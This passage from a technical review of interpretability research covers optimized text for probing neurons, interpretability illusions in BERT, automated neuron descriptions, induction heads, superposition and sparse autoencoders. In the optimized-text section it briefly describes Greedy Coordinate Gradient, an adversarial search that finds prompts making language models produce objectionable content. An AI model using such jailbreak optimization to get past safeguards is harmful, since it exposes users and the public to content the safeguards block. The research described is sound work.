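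*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) also questions whether single directions are the right parts to study. Its method looks for small groups of directions that are active together. In InceptionV1, one such group stays active for curves in every orientation, and its activations trace a closed loop as the curve turns. On this account, the separate curve units and sparse autoencoder directions each give a "fractured view" of one continuous representation.

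The loop can be written as a sum of simpler ones:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ (uₖ · cos kθ + vₖ · sin kθ)

where θ is the orientation, m₀ is the average, k runs over whole numbers, and each pair of directions uₖ and vₖ spans a plane. In plane k, the activations go round k times while the curve turns once. If the loop in that plane is a circle, a unit that reads it along one direction has a response proportional to cos k(θ − φ), where φ is its preferred orientation. For k = 1, it peaks once per turn. For k = 2, it peaks at φ and again 180 degrees away. Some curve-detecting families repeat after half a turn, and *Structuring Sparsity* explains this by their reading the second plane.

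The ten units still respond to curves as Cammarata and colleagues described, but each may correspond to a different position on a single ring. A ring needs at least two directions, so if this account is right, "features correspond to directions" is too simple even for curve detectors, the main example in *Zoom In*.

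## Optimized text for language models

The circuits work started from images optimized to activate individual units. Interpreting a language model's neurons the same way would require optimized text. Several groups have found ways to produce it since 2018, but it never became a standard tool. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) proposes one of the newest methods and still describes searching a dataset as the standard approach.

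### Why a gradient step misses every word

In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to adapt feature visualization to text. They explain that this is difficult because a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there are no intermediate steps between the words "green" and "red".

A language model converts each token into a vector, its embedding, which an optimizer can change gradually, but the vocabulary occupies only isolated points in the space of possible vectors. For example, suppose the inputs to the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) from the two-pixel network are the coordinates of an embedding instead of two pixels, and there are three words, "green" at (1, 0), "red" at (0, 1) and "violet" at (2, −0.5). Starting from (0.6, 0.6), gradient ascent soon reaches (1, 1), where the activation is 1 but there is no word. The nearest words are "green" and "red", and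 the unit is inactive for both. Of the three words, "violet" gives the highest activation, 0.5, but it is further away, so rounding to the nearest word misses it.

In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), Poerner, Roth and Schütze measured how close the vectors produced by such a search are to real words. The average cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the closest word's vector was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

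The methods that made optimized images readable help little with text. Blurring an image averages neighbouring pixels and gives another image, but averaging two neighbouring words does not give a word. Jitter works because an image of a dog shifted by a few pixels still shows a dog, but text has no equally harmless small change. Of the constraints in *Feature Visualization*, only the learned prior has a clear counterpart for text, because a language model can estimate how natural a passage is.

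### Blending words

Poerner and colleagues let the optimizer blend words instead of moving freely. Each position in the text holds a set of weights q, one for every word in the vocabulary, which are positive and add up to one. The network receives the weighted average of the embeddings. In the example, an equal blend of the three words is (1, 1/6), with an activation of 1/6, and the gradient shifts weight towards "violet". A deep network may still respond best to a blend that corresponds to no text, so the researchers used a technique called the Gumbel-softmax to force a choice:

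p = softmax((log q + g) / τ)

Here p is the blend that the network receives, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. The method lowers τ slowly during the search, which shifts the blend from fairly even to nearly all the weight on a single word.

They tested this on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One half predicts the next word, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. The Gumbel-softmax method produced text that activated 160 random output-layer neurons, and groups of hidden-layer neurons, more strongly than the best passages in the corpus. Optimizing embeddings directly, or blending without the Gumbel-softmax, did worse than the corpus search.

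Some of the results were informative. For the output neuron for "race", the best corpus passage was about horses, while the optimized one mixed horse riding with motorcycles. In the visual half of the model, one neuron's best corpus passage was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", but the optimized text contained only content words. This suggests that the visual half ignores words like "a" and "and". However, Poerner and colleagues assumed that text that activates a neuron more strongly represents it better, and did not test whether people could predict a neuron's behaviour from the text.

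The same technique worked poorly on BERT, a much larger transformer that Google published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, and often could not recover the starting activation. Changing one word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but was still unreliable.

They found two likely causes. In one run, the best word for the position was "hands", but the blend gave it very little weight. As the temperature fell, the search settled on word fragments that barely activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but hardly at all to the words with the most similar embeddings, so a gradient would be of little use in finding that word.

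The method did better when it searched for text that would reproduce a whole layer's recorded activations for one sentence. This was easiest for early layers. In some layers, the search replaced "duties" with "interests" and "sites" with "venues", so the activations seem to preserve a word's general meaning better than the exact word. Using a whole layer may have helped because it gives the optimizer much more to match than one neuron does.

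*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) simplified the task by using single-word inputs and ran 5,000 optimization steps for each neuron in a random tenth of 9,216 neurons. Its results were also a reason for caution about interpreting single neurons.

### Swapping one token at a time

A better search method came from research on adversarial attacks. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which finds prompts that make a language model produce objectionable content. GCG always works with real tokens and uses the gradient only to decide which replacements to try. Swapping a token with embedding e for one with embedding e′ should change the activation f by about

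(e′ − e) · ∂f/∂e

GCG picks candidates with high estimates, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best one. The estimate can be badly wrong because a swap is a large step. In the three-word example, the gradient of h1 at "green" is zero, so the estimated effect of swapping in "violet" is also zero, even though "violet" would activate the unit.

Prompts optimized only for activation are gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a fluency term, so that the search maximizes

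L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) · Σ −log P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)

where t is a prompt of n tokens and P is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The sum grows when the text is surprising, and λ sets how much that counts. Since no single λ suits every neuron, their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ. In every round it makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token, and then selects the best prompt for each λ from the whole pool. The user ends up with a range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the neuron weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly.

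"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" applied EPO to Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion weights. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". EPO showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", and especially strongly to combinations such as "ie for example", which suggests that the model detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. Such text is so rare that a dataset search would probably miss it. But the neuron also responds to many other things at activations below 5, and a second neuron, in layer 3, was hard to interpret even at its highest activations.

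Thompson and colleagues compared EPO with a search through 100 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, using 50 random directions in the activations of each of seven layers. EPO reached higher values when any prompt was allowed, but the dataset search did slightly better when they kept only prompts about as predictable as normal text. EPO's results also depended on the random starting prompt. Over 60 runs on the "for example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

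### Newer searches for learned directions

More recent methods mostly target latents, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. Each latent is supposed to stand for one feature, so it should be a better target than a polysemantic neuron. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested optimization on 205 latents from two families of open models, and improved EPO by having another language model periodically rewrite its prompts. Among reasonably fluent texts, all versions of EPO produced higher activations than the top dataset examples for at least about 95% of the latents.

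Cardoso and colleagues worked with 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Their method starts with several separate searches that build prompts from likely next tokens, then refines the results by swapping. It reached higher activations than GCG for 70.4% of the latents and higher than EPO for 78.6%.

The two studies seem to contradict each other about the older methods. EPO beat GCG for 92.4% of latents in *ContextBench*, while GCG beat EPO for 63.2% in *ADAPT*. Much of this discrepancy comes from how the studies compared the methods. *ContextBench* counted only fluent outputs, which excluded most of GCG's, whereas *ADAPT* compared raw activations and gave GCG six independent attempts per latent.

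Optimized text needs to be fluent if the goal is to find inputs that could occur in deployment, but fluency may not matter for understanding a latent. When three raters scored how clearly prompts for 60 latents showed the relevant pattern, adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change its scores. Prompts that activated the latent more strongly were usually rated clearer, and the new method's prompts were rated clearest. But the raters saw each latent's description and top dataset examples next to the prompt, so they only had to recognize a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

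Optimizing text for every latent also takes a lot of compute. One optimization takes about 80 seconds on a GPU, so a single autoencoder with 16,000 latents would need about 15 days. A search through a dataset records the activations of every latent in one pass. Optimization therefore takes less compute for a few chosen latents, but researchers who want to survey a whole model have good reason to use real text.

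### One neuron, three meanings

Real text can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In text from the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top examples included characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who had seen only one of the three sets would have had a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron detects.

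To find out how common this is, the researchers took 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the set contained a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and in 14% of the random sets. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

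Sets of top examples for random directions in the activation space contained patterns 82% of the time, as often as sets for neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples for a neuron or direction is therefore no evidence that the model uses it to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of the activations. Sentences from the four datasets lie in largely separate regions, and sentences with similar content lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood, so they resemble each other. In a different dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood and share something else. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns. The study did find some directions with a stable meaning. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token, the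 token's frequency rose or fell steadily with the activation in all four datasets.

With images, the correlates that *Feature Visualization* warned about in 2017 typically led researchers to misjudge a neuron's scope, such as by taking an eye detector for a face detector. The BERT result is worse, because the three descriptions of neuron 221 have nothing in common. The study covers only one model, though, uses one vector per sentence, and examines earlier layers only informally. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test each interpretation on several datasets. They didn't recommend going back to optimization.

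### Descriptions written and scored by a model

Reading examples by hand is also slow, and in 2023 a team at OpenAI gave the job to GPT-4. The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had led the study of curve detectors. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure, which has remained much the same in later work:

1. Run the model under study on a large amount of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most.
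2. Give GPT-4 these passages with the activation at each token, and have it write a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give a language model only the description and some new passages, and have it predict the neuron's activation at every token.
4. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones.

The score is the correlation between the real activations aᵢ and the predictions sᵢ, where ā and s̄ are their averages:

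score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron, and around 0 if they are unrelated. An invented case with one short text shows how it works:

| | See | for | example | page | nine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | |
| Prediction from "the word 'example'" | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
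| Prediction from "phrases that introduce an example" | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Prediction from "any word after 'for'" | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

The first and last descriptions get the same score, although they would make very different predictions for "for dinner". Only text on which their predictions differ can show which is right, so the scoring has the same weakness as dataset examples. OpenAI acknowledged that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar text because they are "simply describing a correlation".

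The team published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, but many neurons may have no short description, because they are polysemantic or respond to something people have no word for.

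*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to these descriptions. One checks whether the neuron activates on all texts that refer to the described concept and on no others. The other intervenes on the neuron to see whether it carries the concept through the model's computation. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, 2023) had more success with a similar method, often recovering the true function of artificial modules for which it was known.

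Later work applied these written descriptions to the latents of sparse autoencoders and made them cheaper to score. In detection, a language model judges only whether a passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found both at least five times cheaper than the original method of predicting every activation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for the original method and 0.59 for detection.

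The scores remain hard to interpret. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variation to pipeline choices, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of structural shortcuts in the evaluation data. Cardoso and colleagues point out that correlation-based methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

Optimized text could help here by testing a description on inputs that the dataset lacks. Graham and colleagues found a latent with a misleading stored description. The latent mostly responded to the number "1", which EPO revealed but GPT-4o missed when given the description and the top examples. For another latent, the top examples were about recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. These are individual cases, and no one has shown that adding optimized text makes descriptions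 more accurate in general.

The technique that gave feature visualization its name has therefore largely stayed with images, where people learned at least as much from photographs as from optimized images. Even research on vision models has moved from manual visualization towards automated descriptions, according to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), which uses language models to describe neurons in the visual system of monkeys.

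## Induction heads and sparse features in transformers

Optimized text never became a standard tool, but the circuits programme moved from image classifiers to language models. In 2021, Chris Olah and others at the AI company Anthropic began trying to explain transformers from their weights, as the Distill articles had done for parts of InceptionV1. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had to rethink the approach significantly because attention heads are unlike anything in a convolutional network.

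"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" starts with transformers that have at most two layers and no MLPs, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. The paper leaves out MLPs because researchers had had much less success in understanding them, even though they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights. Studying the attention heads soon revealed a readable circuit, the induction head. Efforts to understand the MLPs led to sparse autoencoders.

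### A transformer as a sum

Every attention head adds its output to the residual stream. In a model without MLPs, the final vector at each position is therefore the embedding e of the current token plus the outputs o₁, o₂ and so on of the heads. A matrix W_U converts this vector into logits:

logits = W_U·e + W_U·o₁ + W_U·o₂ + …

This leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalization. Each term contributes separately to the prediction. The first term depends only on the current token, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

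In InceptionV1, a ReLU follows each weighted sum, so the contributions of units add up exactly only between neighbouring layers, whereas in a transformer's residual stream they add up across any number of layers. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one to get "virtual weights", which connect the two layers directly, however many others lie between them.

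A head does two things, and separate weights control each. The first is to decide how much attention Aᵢⱼ position i pays to each position j, up to and including i itself. The second is to copy information from those positions:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢ · W_QK·xⱼ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_OV·xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues call the first part the query-key (QK) circuit and the second the output-value (OV) circuit. With the attention values held fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, as in a convolutional layer before its ReLU.

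The attention score multiplies two vectors from different places, which had almost no precedent in the circuits work except the study of CLIP by Gabriel Goh and colleagues. CLIP turns an image and a caption into one vector each and multiplies them to measure how well they match, so relating an image unit to a word requires multiplying weights from both halves of the model. Some units, such as the one for Spider-Man, respond to writing as well as to pictures, which suggested that written words could mislead the model. The researchers confirmed this when they stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple and CLIP classified it as an iPod.

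To interpret a weight in InceptionV1, researchers first had to learn what the units at both ends represented, and they used optimized images to do so. In a small attention-only model, the tokens at both ends are already readable. Multiplying out the OV circuit gives a table of how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, but each one is easy to understand. Researchers could therefore interpret these weights without feature visualization, though they still needed to know what each weight connected.

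These tables show mistakes as well as abilities. One head in a one-layer model raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". The QK circuit uses "in" or "at" to determine how much the head attends to "keep", but the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep". The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", an error that can be predicted from a table of weights before anyone has observed it.

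### How an induction head completes a pattern

If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, a transformer will often predict B. Elhage and colleagues found that models with two attention layers do this with a pair of heads. Sawant and Krejčí's (2026) *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* illustrates this with invented scores for the short text "Aunt Sally laughed Aunt", where "Aunt" is A and "Sally" is B.

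A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Sally" then encodes both the current token, "Sally", and the previous one, "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", an induction head in the second layer forms a query representing "Aunt". It compares this query with the information each position holds about its preceding token, not with the position's own token.

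| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | nothing | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Sally | preceded by "Aunt" | 4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | laughed | preceded by "Sally" | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Aunt | preceded by "laughed" | 0 | 0.02 |

Position 2 has a score of 4 and the other three positions have scores of 0, so the softmax gives position 2 95% of the attention. The OV circuit then copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Sally". Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the first head changes the keys that the second head compares with its query.

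A one-layer model can learn that "Sally" is a plausible name after "Aunt" and copy it when it appears in the text, but only if it learned the pair in training. The two-layer induction circuit works for any pair. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow each other didn't help, and the induction heads still found the right positions. Nick Cammarata and colleagues ran a similar test when they showed drawn arcs to the curve detectors. In both cases, the researchers removed everything that usually accompanies the supposed cause.

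Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. If the account is right, the QK circuit should match a token with itself, and the OV circuit should raise the logit of whatever token the head attends to. Matrices that map tokens to themselves tend to have positive eigenvalues, and both circuits' matrices did for all the induction heads. They considered whether this test was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition. It mostly isn't, because strong K-composition could just as well have occurred with negative eigenvalues.

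In this example, a map of the induction head's attention correctly highlights "Sally". But like a saliency map over pixels, it does not show the computation that produced the result, which here includes the earlier head that the match depends on.

### From copying to in-context learning

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of this ability. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 experiments in which they removed a head.

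They gave six arguments, and the evidence is much better for small models than for large ones:

| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Correlation | Correlation, from few snapshots |
| Making the heads easier to form shifts the improvement to match | Intervention | Weak evidence from intervention |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Not tested |
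| Some of the heads also do more abstract work | Not the subject | A few examples |
| The weights show how the heads work | Worked out without MLPs | Not worked out |
| Measurements look alike at every size | Basis for the comparison | Analogy |

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 nats to around 0.4. (A gain of 0.4 nats multiplies the probability the model gives the correct token by about 1.5.) Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models had neither the heads nor the improvement.

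But Olsson and colleagues suggest that this may be when a model first learns to make its layers work together, which could enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key. This makes a single layer enough for induction, and one-layer models did acquire in-context learning. The result shows that induction is sufficient for a large improvement in in-context learning, though larger models may have other means of achieving it.

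Removing heads directly tests whether a trained model relies on them. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues call the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning only suggestive. They did not remove heads from their full-scale models, but gave examples of how individual heads behave. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copies random sequences also attended to the corresponding word when the text repeated a sentence in another language. Another attended to earlier lines that fitted the same pattern, such as a month followed by an animal, with about 65% of its attention on correct positions.

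Induction heads exist in language models of many sizes and copy patterns, and this is about as well established as the curve detectors are. The study gives much weaker support for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, which Olsson and colleagues presented as a conjecture.

### Which heads matter in larger models

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the conjecture against a rival mechanism, function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find them, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much this raised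 the probability of the right answer.

Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after ten worked examples, fell much more when they removed function-vector heads than when they removed induction heads. The two kinds are mostly different heads, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads.

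Most of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues arises because the studies used the name "in-context learning" for two different abilities. When measured by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap narrowed as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar division. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more, while the effect of removing induction heads grew with the position in the text.

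Removal experiments can also underestimate the importance of heads, because other heads may take over. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that removing each model's five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain from repetition, with the smallest loss in GPT-2-large. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of silencing every induction head. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, and one with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Silencing the same number of other heads had little effect. Induction heads as a group could therefore still be essential for repetition, despite the small losses in the first study.

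Induction heads are better evidence for universality, the third claim of *Zoom In*, than anything from 2020, at least for the behaviour. The mechanism is less uniform. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 also performs induction another way, where an earlier head copies the position of the previous "Aunt" and the induction head attends to the next position. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads start training as induction heads, and found none that changed in the other direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more abstract function-vector one.

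### Three features in two dimensions

Attention heads are only part of a transformer, and progress on the MLPs seemed to require neurons with one meaning each, but Elhage and colleagues had found few such neurons. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that superposition is much more common in transformers than in vision models, and that whether mechanistic interpretability is useful for safety might depend on solving it.

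*Zoom In* had proposed superposition after finding a car feature spread over units that mainly detect dogs, but no one could be sure what the true features of InceptionV1 were. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they chose. Each network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them.

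Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and must represent three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). Let their directions be 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. The dot product of any two different directions is −0.5, so each feature that is present interferes with the other two by lowering their dot products with the activation by half a unit.

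| Features present | Activation | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the ReLU removes all the interference, so the readings are correct. With two, both readings are half what they should be, and with three, the features cancel out.

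Superposition reduces error only when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, so they seldom occur together. If each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, superposition gives an average squared error of about 0.004. A network that gives features 1 and 2 a dimension each and ignores the third has an error of 0.05, more than ten times as much. If each feature is present half the time, superposition has an error of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for the network that ignores the third feature.

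The trained networks represented more features when the features were sparser. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, they represented only the two most important features when all five were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they have a positive dot product of 0.31, which a ReLU alone would not remove. The networks therefore learned negative constants that push these small values below zero.

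An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with n. A language model might therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, and each neuron would respond to a mixture of them. In the three-feature example, no coordinate corresponds to a single feature, although the features are distinct.

The ideas of features as directions and polysemantic units, and the name "superposition", came from the vision work. *Toy Models of Superposition* added a demonstration in networks whose features are known and an account of when superposition should occur. The demonstration does not show that real models work this way, and the paper states that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

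One way to make neurons easier to interpret would be to build models without superposition. According to the June 2022 entry in the index of Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, changing the activation function increased the share of neurons that appeared to correspond to understandable concepts. But Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) abandoned this approach in *Towards Monosemanticity* after finding that a neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition.

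Their explanation uses one neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

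### How a sparse autoencoder works

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and search its activations for the directions afterwards. Bricken and colleagues trained a second, much simpler network for this purpose. Let x be the vector of a layer's activations. The encoder computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights, cᵢ is a learned constant and b is a learned vector that serves as a starting point. The decoder rebuilds the activations from these numbers and one learned direction dᵢ of length 1 per feature:

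x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

There are more features than neurons, often many times more. Training adjusts all the weights over billions of activations to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity, with a strength set by λ. Neither term measures meaning or what the model does with the activations next.

The three-feature example shows why the sparsity term is needed. Four directions along the axes, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), are enough to rebuild every activation perfectly. But rebuilding the activation for feature 2 alone, (−0.5, 0.87), takes two of these directions, with a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A dictionary that contains d₂ needs an activity of only 1. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity term favours the true directions, and it can do so only because features rarely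 occur together.

This encoder is deliberately weak. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the dot products give 0.5 for each, and no choice of weights lets a single ReLU per feature handle every combination of the three features. More powerful algorithms can search for the best combination separately for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several but worried that these algorithms might recover features that the language model's own layers cannot extract, since those layers are about as simple as the encoder.

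The technique comes from sparse dictionary learning, not from saliency maps or feature visualization. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues produced independently of the Anthropic group, treats finding features as the sparse dictionary learning problem that Bruno Olshausen and David Field had described in 1997. Olshausen and Field were studying vision in the brain and wanted to know how a few active cells could represent a natural image. The reason for using the method on a neural network came from the circuits programme, whose researchers believed that features are directions that the neurons obscure.

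Researchers usually label a feature from dataset examples, by reading passages that activate it or having a language model describe them. They also look at which tokens' logits its direction raises. Neither step shows that the direction matters to the model, so they also test it by steering, which means setting the feature to a chosen value v while the model runs:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ)·dᵢ

Everything else in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, stays the same. If the label is "Arabic script", setting v to a high value should make the model write Arabic. The autoencoder's training did not use this effect on the model's output, so a successful result is independent evidence for the label.

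The nearest equivalent to steering in the vision work is Olah's removal of a unit from the dog circuit. Steering can also add a feature where it was absent, and anyone can judge the text that the language model then produces. But pushing a feature far beyond its natural range creates activations that never occur in ordinary use, so the result shows what the feature can cause, not necessarily what it does at normal strength.

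### From 512 neurons to a production model

*Towards Monosemanticity* applied the method to a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues described it as in some sense the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail.

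Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful result. People should be able to describe when a feature is active, the description should also fit the feature's effects on later layers, and the features together should account for much of what the MLP does. They trace the first condition to the criteria that Cammarata and colleagues had used for curve detectors, so they took a standard of evidence as well as a concept from the circuits programme. The standard was harder to apply to thousands of features than to ten curve detectors, and they examined only a few features in comparable depth. One was active mainly on Arabic script and another on base64, a way of encoding data as text. Setting either to a high value made the model produce text of that kind.

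The researchers spent considerable time looking for a measure, comparable to the test loss of an ordinary network, of whether the autoencoder as a whole had found the right features, but they found nothing satisfactory. Without such a measure, they took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description, though they thought it significant that similar features appeared in different models.

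In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic moved from the toy model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. The best-known feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they clamped the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

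This feature closely resembles CLIP's Spider-Man unit, since both respond to one subject in words and pictures. CLIP had a single unit for the subject, but researchers had to find the direction in Claude 3 Sonnet first. The resemblance is good evidence that the first claim of *Zoom In* extends to large language models, if "feature" means a direction rather than a neuron. However, a few memorable features are weak evidence about the millions of others, and later tests of sparse autoencoders on random networks raised doubts about what can be concluded from a well-labelled feature.

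### Newer dictionaries and transcoders

Researchers soon changed the sparsity penalty because it makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true activation is 1 and no other feature is present, minimizing (1 − f)² + λf gives f = 1 − λ/2, which is too low. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) dropped the penalty and instead kept only the k most active features for each input, setting the rest to zero. Sparse autoencoders of various kinds are still widely used. For example, the studies of optimized text from 2025 and 2026 took most of their targets from sparse autoencoders.

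A more basic problem for researchers who want circuits as well as features is that an autoencoder trained on an MLP's activations identifies the features present but does not show how the MLP computed them from its input. Tracing a feature back to an earlier layer means going through many polysemantic neurons, each of which applies a non-linear function, and the strength of the connection varies with the input.

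A transcoder imitates the MLP instead of rebuilding its activations. It takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output y with a few active features:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

ŷ = b + Σ fᵢ·dᵢ

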